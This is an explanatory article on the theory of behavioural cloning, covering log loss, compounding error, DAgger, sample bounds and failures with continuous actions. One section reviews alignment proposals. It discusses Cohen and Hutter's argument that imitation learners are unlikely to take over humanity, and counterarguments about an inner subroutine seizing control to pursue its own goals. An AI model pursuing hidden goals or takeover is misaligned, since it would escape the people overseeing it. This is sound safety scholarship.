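# Whether behavioural cloning can guarantee acceptable performance

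## What behavioural cloning is and what a guarantee would have to say

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by fitting a model to recordings of a demonstrator, a person or program that already performs the task. It is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from demonstrations, without a score to maximise or a hand-written program. The model learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. Engineers then connect the model's predictions to the controls, and the resulting machine, called a clone, does whatever the model predicts the demonstrator would do next.

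*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides behavioural cloning into four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form of model, choose a loss function (a measure of how far the model's predictions fall from the demonstrator's actions), and adjust the model to make the loss as small as possible. None of these steps checks whether the demonstrator acted well. The textbook explicitly assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal, or at least good.

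*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early case in which three people each flew the same plan 30 times in a flight simulator: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, turn, come back and land. The simulator logged every control movement with the state of the aircraft a moment earlier, to allow for human reaction time, producing about 90,000 events. A decision-tree program turned each pilot's log into if-then rules. These rules flew the plane very smoothly, apparently because simplifying the trees had removed the pilots' slips and corrections. But the rules contained nothing about the purpose of the flight, and they could fail entirely in situations outside the logs.

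Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that much of machine learning amounts to behavioural cloning, since image recognisers copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. A language model that learns to predict the next word of human text also fits the description. Few engineers outside robotics would say that they do behavioural cloning, but the question of what follows from predicting a person well applies to their systems as well as to aeroplanes and robot arms.

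### Policies and log loss

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action. One complete run under a policy yields a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish, and the number of decisions in the run is the horizon, H. Reward is a number that scores conduct at each step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average:

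$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big]$$

In imitation learning, the learner trains without seeing the rewards r. The goal is still for its runs to earn high rewards, which someone could in principle measure.

Training uses the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the action the demonstrator took. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Behavioural cloning adds up the losses over all the recordings and looks for the policy with the smallest total.

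Take a driver who meets a thousand red lights, stops at 999 of them and runs one. Suppose the situations look identical in the recordings, so that a policy comes down to a single number p, the probability of running the light. Each recorded stop costs −ln(1−p) and the one violation costs −ln p. At p = 0.001 the stops cost about 0.001 apiece, or 1.00 together, and the violation costs 6.91, which makes 7.91. Other values of p do worse:

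| How often the policy runs a red light | Total log loss over the 1,000 recordings |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the driver's own rate) | 7.91 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 8.21 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.52 |
| never | infinite |

The loss is lowest when the policy runs red lights exactly as often as the recorded driver did. In the other rows, a policy that runs twice as many red lights as the driver has a lower loss than one that runs a hundredth as many. The policy that never runs one has the highest loss, because it gave zero probability to something that happened. The formula treats running a red light as an event whose frequency the policy has to match, not as a mistake.

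### Matching, scoring well, and being acceptable

"The clone performs as well as the demonstrator" can mean several things, and the driver separates them.

A guarantee of acceptable performance can mean one of three things. The first is that the clone's trajectories have the same probability distribution as the demonstrator's, so that if the demonstrator does something one time in ten, the clone does too. The second is that the clone's average reward, J(clone), is close to the demonstrator's, J(demonstrator). The third is that the clone's conduct is acceptable on every occasion, where the acceptable set in a situation is the actions or answers the demonstrator would approve there. The recordings are a poor guide to the limits of this set. If a question has forty good answers, the recording usually shows only one of them, and the recordings may also include actions outside the set, since people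 do things they don't approve of.

Now suppose the clone is perfect, so it runs each red light with exactly the driver's probability, p = 0.001. Because its distribution of behaviour is identical to the driver's, it earns the same average reward, whatever the reward is. Over a thousand red lights, it still has about a 63% chance of running at least one. A fleet of 100,000 such cars, each meeting twenty red lights a day, would produce about 2,000 violations daily. The people the fleet replaced also produced about 2,000, so a comparison of averages shows nothing wrong. Yet the driver, if shown a recording of a violation, would presumably call it a lapse.

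The rate isn't fanciful. The US Federal Highway Administration relays counts that Iowa State University made from videotape in 2000: between 0.45 and 6.08 violations per thousand vehicles entering a junction, leaving aside one outlier at 38.5. (That is per vehicle entering, not per red light met, so it fixes only the order of magnitude.)

There are other ways to meet one target and miss another. A car that always stops at red lights doesn't quite match a driver who occasionally runs them, but it is the better car. A clone that runs three times as many red lights as the driver but saves a few minutes on each journey may still match the driver's average reward, if the time saved offsets the extra violations. Matching the driver's whole distribution of behaviour is more demanding, because it guarantees the same average for every possible reward, but it only makes the clone as acceptable as the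 driver.

### Where the question comes from

The alignment literature turned to imitation because goals are hard to specify. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it close to impossible to write by hand an objective that a very capable system could safely pursue. One alternative was to have the system do what a trusted person would have done, given some time to think. In their concrete version of the problem, a system A has a large set of a particular human's past questions and answers, and must answer questions in ordinary language as that human would. They asked how to train A with a statistical guarantee that it "eventually robustly generates good answers".

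The training data are a person's answers, and the task is to produce the sort of answer that person would give, but the guarantee is about good answers. Imitation can guarantee good answers only if the person reliably gives them and the imitation keeps whatever made them good. Taylor and colleagues did not claim to know how to achieve this. They suggested, among other things, training a second system to judge whether an answer came from the human, and they knew of no work that had settled which imitation tasks allow a guarantee of any kind. They also doubted whether imitation would scale. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could well be harder to learn than engineering.

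Paul Christiano put the same hope more plainly in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from his writings on AI control that ultimately rejects it. The essay describes a "copycat", a machine that works out how its user would act at each point and then acts that way itself. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." A copycat won't plot to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place. Christiano answers some quick objections. If it is unclear what a person would do "in the AI's situation", we can imagine the person operating the machine by remote control. If people are clumsy at remote control, a person with an AI assistant can supply the demonstrations. He rejects the promise because a machine that can't do exactly what its user does has to approximate, and the closest approximation may be a bad one (his example is a block-stacking robot).

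The driver runs about one red light in a thousand, so a copycat can run one and still keep its promise to do nothing its user wouldn't do, even though running a red light is unacceptable. Log loss also doesn't enforce that promise. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.001 to a manoeuvre the driver never makes, such as swerving onto the pavement. That leaves 0.001 less probability for the other actions, which raises the loss by only about 0.001 per recorded decision, whereas giving zero probability to something the driver did would make the loss infinite. With enough data the small increases add up and training will reduce the stray probability, but the pressure is weakest against the actions the promise is meant to rule out.

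*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends a narrower version of the argument, which covers only human extinction. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept everyone's death. A learner that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to tell from one, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well. Most of the paper rebuts six counterarguments, many of which involve a subroutine inside the learner that takes over its behaviour to pursue goals of its own. Restricting the claim to things that no human has done avoids the red-light problem, but it also means that the argument doesn't cover ordinary bad conduct, which is common in human recordings. The argument also depends on the learner imitating accurately in circumstances that no human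 has ever been in, where there are no recordings to check it against.

### Kinds of guarantee

These proposals differ in what they require. A guarantee can cover the average over many runs or every single case. It can compare the clone with its demonstrator or with an absolute standard. It may also depend on assumptions about what the learner can represent, and many of the qualifications attached to guarantees concern these assumptions.

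Most theoretical guarantees for behavioural cloning bound the clone's average performance relative to the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues bound the regret, J(demonstrator) − J(clone), and stress that the demonstrator is an arbitrary policy, "not assumed to be optimal." If the demonstrator performs badly, the bound guarantees only that the clone will not do much worse on average. Their main results also assume realisability, meaning that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. They extend the guarantees to the misspecified case, where it cannot, but leave a thorough study of that case to others.

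The copycat's promise is also relative, but it covers every case. The closest proven result is probably in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which bounds the probabilities of events instead of average scores. Its imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. Because the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. It therefore acts alone only in ways it is confident the demonstrator might have acted. This makes it cautious about actions the demonstrator wouldn't take, an error that log loss penalises only weakly. If an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting, it stays unlikely with the imitator acting, though the bound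 tightens very slowly as the event gets rarer.

In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, the demonstrator picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who each quit if they conclude that the recommendations no longer follow the right pattern. In twenty simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. The method needs a demonstrator who stays on call, so it is no longer behavioural cloning, which works from recordings alone. It also needs realisability, which Cohen and colleagues concede won't hold in many real settings.

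Taylor and colleagues wanted a still stronger guarantee, of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." This covers every case and does not mention a demonstrator. Their precedent was a 2008 framework called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible, answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a human for the correct label. Under the right conditions, it asks a limited number of times and makes no critical errors. One of those conditions is again realisability, since unanimous agreement proves little if no hypothesis in the set is correct. When Taylor and colleagues wrote, efficient versions existed only for simple families of hypotheses. KWIK also relies on different data. Behavioural cloning has only a record of what happened, whereas a KWIK learner receives correct labels, which are in effect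 human judgements of what should happen. If the driver gave a thousand such labels, they would presumably all be "stop".

Even measuring absolute performance is hard with log loss. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* considers scoring an imitator by the log probability it gave to the human's real answers, and lists as a drawback that one can't easily tell when the model is doing badly in absolute terms. In the red-light example, 7.91 is the best possible total for that driver. For a driver who stopped at all thousand lights, the best possible total is 0, and 7.91 would mean the clone runs nearly eight lights in a thousand. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing how unpredictable the demonstrator is, which is usually unknown.

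### From good predictions to acceptable conduct

The case for trusting a clone is seldom written out in full. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. The demonstrator's conduct is acceptable.
2. The clone predicts that conduct well on recorded situations.
3. So the clone's own runs resemble the demonstrator's.
4. So the clone scores about as well as the demonstrator by any bounded standard.
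5. So the clone's conduct is acceptable.

Training measures only the accuracy of the predictions. Accurate predictions did not make the flight-simulator clones fly like the pilot, because the recordings contain the situations that the pilot's actions led to, while a clone in flight meets the situations that its own actions lead to.

If scores are bounded, a clone that closely resembles the demonstrator must have a similar average score. Suppose the clone's distribution over trajectories differs from the demonstrator's by at most 1% of the probability, and every run scores between 0 and 100. Their average scores can then differ by at most one point. Without a lower bound on scores, there is no such limit, because the 1% might contain something arbitrarily bad. Cohen and colleagues think real stakes have no such lower bound. A bounded loss misses the difference between an event whose probability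 rises from 1% to 2% and one whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1%. The second is much more worrying, they argue, because people usually have good reasons for keeping such events so rare.

The last step depends heavily on "acceptable" meaning the same thing in the opening premise and the conclusion. If it means acceptable on every occasion, the driver makes the premise false, as would almost any human demonstrator recorded for long enough. If it means acceptable on the whole, the premise is easy to grant, but the conclusion then allows for running one red light in a thousand.

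## When low prediction error guarantees performance close to the demonstrator's

There are theorems that limit how much worse than the demonstrator a clone can do, although a low error rate on the demonstrator's recordings doesn't by itself settle how well the clone will do once it acts. The theorems are cleanest when the actions come from a finite list (a game button is either up or down) and the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Most robots fail the first condition because their motors take continuous commands, and learners that copy people probably fail the second more often than not. But the simple case shows where prediction error turns into lost performance, and the results for it are more favourable than researchers thought for more than a decade.

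### The quadratic bound

Suppose a demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, and a task consists of H decisions that each earn between 0 and 1 unit of reward. Let e be the clone's error rate, the chance that it would choose differently from the demonstrator, averaged over the decisions in the demonstrator's own runs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much less reward the clone earns than the demonstrator. For a given e, this bound grows with the square of H.

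The clone's run looks just like one of the demonstrator's up to the moment when the clone first chooses differently. The chance that this moment comes at a given step is therefore no larger than the clone's error rate at that step on the demonstrator's situations. Adding up all H steps, the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator at all is at most He. The recordings give no information about what the clone will do after that, so assume the worst, which is that it loses all H units. Then

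$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; He \times H \;=\; H^2 e$$

where π* is the demonstrator's policy and π̂ is the clone.

If H = 1,000 and e = 0.0001, the clone agrees with the demonstrator on 99.99% of decisions, which would be excellent accuracy in most prediction tasks. It departs from the demonstrator in at most 10% of its runs, but each of those runs may lose all 1,000 units, so the average loss can reach 100 units per run. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) contrasts this with the H × e mistakes per run that one would hope for from ordinary supervised learning, or 0.1 here.

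Low prediction error on the demonstrations does not by itself guarantee good performance, because a cloned model's mistakes affect the inputs it receives next. In ordinary supervised learning, an image classifier gets the same next picture whether or not it mistakes a dog for a wolf. In driving, a steering mistake moves the car off the centre of the road, where the camera captures images that rarely occur in the demonstrations. The model errs more often on these images, so the car drifts closer to the edge, where the images are even less familiar. Researchers call this compounding error.

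*Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives an example in which the loss nearly reaches this bound. It has three situations, here called start, road and ditch. Each step on the road earns 1 unit, and the start and the ditch earn nothing. The demonstrator takes action a1 at the start, reaches the road and stays there, which earns 999 units in a run of 1,000 decisions. The clone copies the demonstrator perfectly on the road, but at the start it takes action a2 with probability 0.1 and lands in the ditch. No recording shows the ditch, so the clone has not learned how to act there and stays put. All its prediction error falls on the first decision of each run, so the average over 1,000 decisions is 0.0001, the same error rate as before. But the clone earns nothing in a tenth of its runs, so on average it earns 99.9 units less than the demonstrator.

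The loss is greatest when all the errors fall on the first decision. If the clone erred at the same rate at every step and every departure ended in a ditch, it would lose about 48 units, because it loses less when it departs later. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a similar case from Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to predict from its own output. The paper's formula gives about 47 expected mistakes in a sequence of 1,000 at an error rate of 0.0001. A sequence with two possible symbols gives the same count if an error makes every later symbol wrong until a second error happens to correct it.

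### Recoverability

The damage a departure does depends on how hard it is to recover. Bagnell suggests reading the horizon in the bound as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can keep doing damage, which may be much shorter than the run. Ross and colleagues make this precise with a quantity u, now usually called recoverability, which is the most damage one wrong action can do if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a driver can bring a drifting car back to the middle of the lane in a few steps, u is a few units, but it can be as large as H if the car has gone over a cliff.

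Their proof imagines runs in which the clone acts for a while and the demonstrator finishes. Moving the handover one step later costs at most u, and costs anything only if the clone errs at that step. After H such moves the clone is acting alone, and the total cost is at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; u H e'$$

where e′ is the clone's error rate on the situations that the clone itself reaches. With u = 5, H = 1,000 and e′ = 0.0001, the loss is at most half a unit, where the quadratic bound allowed 100.

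The improvement depends on e′ being small, and e′ can't be measured from recordings of the demonstrator. Suppose that in Janson's example action a1 leads from the ditch back to the road. The demonstrator would take it at once and so lose only one unit after a wrong action at the start, which makes the task about as forgiving as possible. The clone still loses 99.9 units. Its error rate is 0.0001 on the demonstrator's situations but about 0.1 on its own, because in a tenth of its runs it stays in the ditch, taking the wrong action every time. A forgiving task helps a clone only if the clone has learned to recover from mistakes, and a competent demonstrator's recordings seldom include recoveries.

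### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's simplest remedy trains a separate policy for each step. The learner acts for the first few steps, the demonstrator takes over, and the next policy learns from what the demonstrator does there. Every policy then trains on the kind of situation it will meet, but a task of 1,000 decisions needs 1,000 policies in sequence. Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which trains one policy repeatedly:

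1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recordings, as in behavioural cloning.
2. That policy acts, and the system records the situations it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The demonstrator labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken. The label goes into the data, but the machine doesn't carry it out.
4. The learner adds the new labels to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
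5. The cycle repeats from step 2, and at the end the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the demonstrator controls some steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with useless situations. In Janson's example, one round can be enough. The clone falls into the ditch, the demonstrator labels the ditch "a1", and the next clone climbs out. If it still errs at the start in a tenth of its runs, it now loses only 0.1 units on average.

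This process may not settle down, since each new policy may reach new situations. Ross and colleagues treat it as a game played in rounds. In each round the learner commits to a policy and is scored on that policy's error in the situations it reaches. Some training methods have a "no-regret" property in such games, which means that over enough rounds their average error comes close to that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. So if one policy could have predicted the demonstrator's labels well across all the rounds, the learner's policies did nearly as well on average, and at least one of them did as well as the average. That policy has a low e′, as the recoverability bound requires. As Bagnell puts it, either the labels become too hard to predict or one of the policies performs well.

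With finite data, one version of the theorem requires a number of rounds that grows as u²H², which is 25 million for u = 5 and H = 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The method seems to need far fewer in practice, since Ross and colleagues used 20 rounds in their experiments.

One experiment used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person demonstrated the steering. The learner was a linear formula that turned the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second, and one lap gave about 1,000 labelled images. According to Bagnell, plain cloning fell off three or four times a lap, however many laps the person recorded. The laps were nearly alike and contained hardly any recoveries. DAgger used the same formula, almost never fell off after five rounds, and never fell off after fifteen. SMILe, an earlier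 interactive method that ends with a random mixture of policies, still fell off about twice a lap after twenty rounds. Bagnell notes that the clone's error on held-out images was close to its training error and that a linear formula was adequate for the task, which rules out both overfitting and too simple a model as explanations for the clone's failure.

In Super Mario Bros. the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings didn't show what to do right beside an obstacle. More recordings didn't help. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger travelled 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 when the planner kept a shrinking share of control in early rounds. A third experiment, on handwritten words, showed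 a much smaller effect. A program that read each letter separately got 82% of them right, one trained with the correct previous letter as an extra input got 83.6%, and DAgger got 85.5%. In this task the program's earlier predictions make up only a small part of its next input, so a mistake has little effect on later predictions.

### Scoring whole runs

Janson's faulty clone proves that an error rate of 0.0001 can go with a loss of 99.9 units, but not that training would produce such a clone. Suppose the demonstrator takes a1 at the start of all 100 recorded runs. The faulty clone gave that action probability 0.9, so its log loss is 0.105 per run and 10.5 in total, while the demonstrator's own policy has a total of 0. Averaged over 100,000 decisions, the difference is only about 0.0001 per decision, which is easy to overlook. But training compares total losses, so it would select the correct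 policy over the faulty clone if the correct policy is available.

Foster and colleagues built their 2024 theorems on this point. The simplest version needs only elementary probability. Suppose the learner chooses from a list Π of deterministic policies, |Π| of them in all, and the demonstrator's policy is on the list. Call a policy bad if it would choose differently from the demonstrator somewhere in more than a fraction p of the demonstrator's runs. A bad policy agrees with all n recorded runs with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−pn). The chance that any bad policy on the list passes is therefore at most |Π| exp(−pn). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure one is prepared to accept, gives

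$$p = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every policy that fits all the recordings departs from the demonstrator in at most this fraction of runs. The horizon has dropped out, because a run counts as one observation however many decisions it contains. Ross and Bagnell's argument multiplies e by H to bound the chance of a departure, whereas this argument bounds that chance directly.

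If the demonstrator's choices vary, even a perfect clone will often choose differently, so Foster and colleagues compare whole distributions of runs. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance. If P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities of a trajectory τ under two policies, it is

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_{\tau} \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

which is 0 if the policies produce the same runs equally often and 2 if they have no run in common. Take the driver who runs one red light in a thousand, and consider journeys with a thousand red lights each. A clone that runs two in a thousand lies at a squared distance of about 0.16 from the driver. A car that never runs one lies at 0.79. The safer car is further away, just as it had the higher log loss.

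Log loss controls this distance because part of the calculation cancels. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the world's probabilities for what follows them, and the world's part is the same for every policy. The policy with the lowest total log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most likely. A standard argument about such fits gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

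$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat{\pi}}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where P with a policy as superscript is the distribution of runs under that policy. Π may now contain policies that choose at random.

Let R be the most reward a run can earn. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the clone's chance of ever departing from the demonstrator's actions is at most the squared distance, so its average loss of reward is at most R times the squared distance, ignoring constant factors. If the demonstrator is stochastic, the loss can be as large as R times the distance itself, which is larger than its square when the distance is below 1. With a squared distance of 0.01 and R = 1,000, the limits are 10 units of reward for a deterministic demonstrator and 100 for a stochastic one.

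Demonstrators who act randomly are harder to match, even on a single choice. If a demonstrator always turns left at a junction, the learner can copy this from one recording. If they turn left half the time, and only left turns earn a reward, the learner has to estimate how often they turn left. After 10,000 recordings, its estimate will typically be off by half a percentage point, and halving that error takes four times as many recordings.

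*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) lists the rates for tasks with a reward of up to one unit per decision, where R = H. The performance loss is of order H log|Π|/n for a deterministic demonstrator and H√(log|Π|/n) for a stochastic one. Earlier analyses based on counting mistakes instead of log loss gave H²/n. If the only reward is one unit for finishing the task, R is 1 and the explicit dependence on the horizon disappears.

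The loss can still depend on the horizon through log|Π|. A policy that looks up one of 10 actions for each of 1,000 situations has log|Π| of about 2,300. If the policy may use a different table at each of 1,000 steps, log|Π| is 1,000 times as large, and the loss grows with H² again. The favourable result therefore applies to policies that use the same rule throughout a run, as neural networks usually do. The amount of data in this result is the number of whole runs. A run of 300 decisions contains three times as many labels as a run of 100, so longer tasks still need more labels even if the number of runs stays the same.

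Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and BeamRider, an Atari game. They trained clones on different numbers of recorded runs at several horizons, and rescaled the reward so that longer runs couldn't earn more. As the horizon grew, the loss didn't increase in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. This is what the theorem predicts, but two simulated tasks are a small sample, and the simplest version of the theory doesn't cover Walker2d's continuous commands.

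They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, letting the learner consult the demonstrator during training can't improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case. This doesn't contradict the kart experiment, in which the clone kept falling off the track however many laps it learned from, because that experiment met neither condition of the theorem. Its steering was continuous, its training minimised squared error, and no linear formula steers exactly as a person does. Mario's buttons were discrete, but the planner chose them using information that the learner never received. DAgger's advantage in these games probably came from such mismatches with the theorem's conditions.

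### How much data the bound requires

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. Its log|Π| is about 22 million, so guaranteeing a squared distance of 0.01 takes about 4.4 billion recorded runs. If each run lasted as long as a kart lap, roughly 200 seconds, the recordings would total about 28,000 years.

| Policies the learner can choose from | log\|Π\| | Recorded runs for a squared distance of 0.01 |
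|---|---|---|
| One table: 1,000 situations, 10 actions | 2,300 | 460,000 |
| The kart's linear formula: 1,426 numbers of 32 bits | 31,600 | 6.3 million |
| A separate table for each of 1,000 steps | 2.3 million | 460 million |
| A network with a million 32-bit parameters | 22 million | 4.4 billion |

Nobody records 4.4 billion runs, but clones learn useful behaviour from far fewer. The bound gives a sufficient amount of data, which may be more than necessary. It counts every setting of the parameters as a separate policy, although vast numbers of settings produce the same behaviour, and it covers even the hardest demonstrator the network could represent. Because the bound is so loose, an engineer can't use it to certify an ordinary network. With 10,000 recorded runs, the theorem limits the million-parameter network's squared distance to about 4,400, which is uninformative because the squared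 distance can never exceed 2.

For a deterministic demonstrator, a much easier check is to hold back some recorded runs and count those in which the clone would have chosen differently at any point. If a deterministic clone agrees on every decision in 300 held-back runs, one can be 95% confident that it departs from the demonstrator in no more than 1% of runs, and so loses at most 10 units in 1,000 on average. The check works for a network of any size and doesn't require realisability. Accuracy per decision, the more usual figure, doesn't show how many runs contain an error. Over 300 runs of 1,000 decisions each, 99.99% accuracy means 30 errors, which might all fall in one run or be spread over thirty.

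The check fails for human demonstrators, who don't always act the same way in the same situation. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that whether a robot completes its task depends on the physical effects of its actions, not on whether the sequence of actions is plausible. Engineers therefore have to let the clone act and observe the results.

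Human lapses also make cloning harder if the aim is to match what the demonstrator meant to do. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers recordings of an expert whose intended action is replaced, with probability η at each step, by one drawn from a known distribution of errors. The clone has to match the error-free expert, which in the red-light example means the driver who always stops. A version of cloning that allows for the noise still works in principle, but the bound on the squared distance now includes the factor (1 − η) to the power −(H + 2). For 1,000 decisions, this multiplies the data requirement by about 2.7 if the lapse rate is one in a thousand, and by about 24,000 if it is one in a hundred. The alternative in the paper's subtitle is on-policy distillation, in which the learner produces the runs and the expert gives feedback on them, much as in DAgger.

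## Robots with continuous actions

A robot's motor command is usually a real number, such as a torque, and a clone almost never outputs exactly the number the demonstrator chose. If the demonstrator applies 2.4130 newton-metres and the clone 2.4131, the robot will probably move in the same way, but a count of departures treats the difference as an error like any other. The guarantees for discrete actions limit the clone's lost reward to the chance of a departure multiplied by the most reward a run can earn. With torques that chance is about 100% from the first decision, so the guarantees don't rule out a clone that loses all the reward.

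Recording more runs doesn't make a clone's continuous commands match the demonstrator's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that has to recover a gently sloping curve from n exact samples. Its typical error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the probability that its prediction is at least slightly wrong stays at 1. The squared Hellinger distance also ignores how small the errors are. Two deterministic policies whose torques always differ slightly have no run in common, so their distance is 2, the maximum. A guarantee for robots therefore has to be based on how far the clone's commands are from the demonstrator's and how errors of that size affect the machine.

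### A stable machine with an unstable clone

Engineers call a system stable if disturbances to it die away. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this property. Take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and commands u and u′. The system is stable in their sense if

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

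for some constant C and some ρ below 1. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a jolt loses 99.5% of its effect within 50 steps, and an error of one unit in every command never moves the system more than ten units off course.

Cloning is safe in such a system if the system stays stable with the clone at the controls. The clone's execution error (the extra cost it incurs when it acts) is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its total training error, where L measures how steeply its commands change with the state. For the numbers above and L = 1, the factor is 30 for a run of any length. But the recordings show only that the system is stable with the demonstrator at the controls.

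The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues exploits this gap. They construct a family of problems in which the system is stable both on its own and with the demonstrator acting, and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. For any method that produces smooth, deterministic clones, at least one problem in the family gives

$$\text{execution error} \;\ge\; c \cdot \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

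where ε_n is the training error that a good learner can reach with n recordings, M measures how sharply the policy can bend, and c is a constant. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 decisions and 17,000 after 200. A robot that receives 50 commands a second makes 200 decisions in four seconds.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. In one version, the state has two coordinates, x and y, and the robot has two motors, with commands u and v. The next state in system A is

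$$x' = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, \qquad y' = -0.3x + 0.6y + v$$

and in system B it is

$$x' = -0.95x + 0.3y + u, \qquad y' = 0.6y + v$$

Both systems come to rest if the motors stay off. System A does so because a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y then pulls x back. The demonstrator for A sets u = −1.2x − 0.3y and v = 0.3x, and the demonstrator for B sets u = 0.95x − 0.3y and v = 0. If a recorded run starts with x = 0, both demonstrators set u = −0.3y and v = 0, and x stays at zero throughout. The recordings therefore show how to respond to y but not to x.

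Near the rest point, a smooth policy is almost linear, so the clone's first command is roughly u = ax − 0.3y for some number a. The clone has copied the −0.3y term correctly, and this term cancels the pull that kept system A stable. Each step now multiplies x by 1.2 + a in system A and by a − 0.95 in system B.

| Clone's response to x | Multiplier in system A | Multiplier in system B |
|---|---|---|
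| a = −1.2 (as A's demonstrator) | 0 | −2.15 |
| a = −0.125 (best compromise) | 1.075 | −1.075 |
| a = 0 (ignores x) | 1.2 | −0.95 |
| a = 0.95 (as B's demonstrator) | 2.15 | 0 |

No value of a keeps both multipliers between −1 and 1. Even with the best value, x grows by 7.5% a step and is about 1,400 times as large after 100 steps. Any small deviation from zero starts this growth. Half of the recorded runs begin in another region, where the learner can only approximate the curve of the demonstrator's commands, and the clone's error there moves x away from zero.

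Leaving the motors off would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't be imitation, because the demonstrators visibly do something else. Engineers who knew which system they had could reject any clone that destabilised it. The theorem assumes that they don't know. Under that assumption, it applies to every method that learns only from recordings, even one that is also given the rewards.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their construction. As training went on, an ordinary clone's loss on held-out recordings fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Sending random commands to the motors did worse than the clone at first and better later, because the stable system damped the random errors while the clone amplified its own. The example rules out any general guarantee that rests only on a stable machine, a smooth demonstrator and a low training error. It is a worst case built for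 the purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary robots behave this way.

### Unstable machines and imperfect demonstrations

Some machines, such as balancing robots, are stable only while they are being controlled. For these, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows as 2^H over H decisions. It holds for every kind of clone, including those that remember the whole run or act at random. Constants aside, an error of one part in a million reaches the bound's maximum after about 20 decisions. The proof applies only to systems with enough state variables, at least 43 for a run of 100 decisions.

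They also prove that plain behavioural cloning with a smooth policy works if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the recorded states are sufficiently spread out. Its execution error then grows only in proportion to H. "Spread out" means roughly that the states have a smooth probability density in every direction, with little of it near the edge of the covered region. In the example above, a single recording with x = 0.1 and y = 0 would distinguish the two demonstrators, since one would respond with −0.12 and the other with +0.095.

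A skilled demonstrator's recordings usually lack this spread, but engineers can sometimes produce it by adding random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands.

### How other kinds of policy escape the bound

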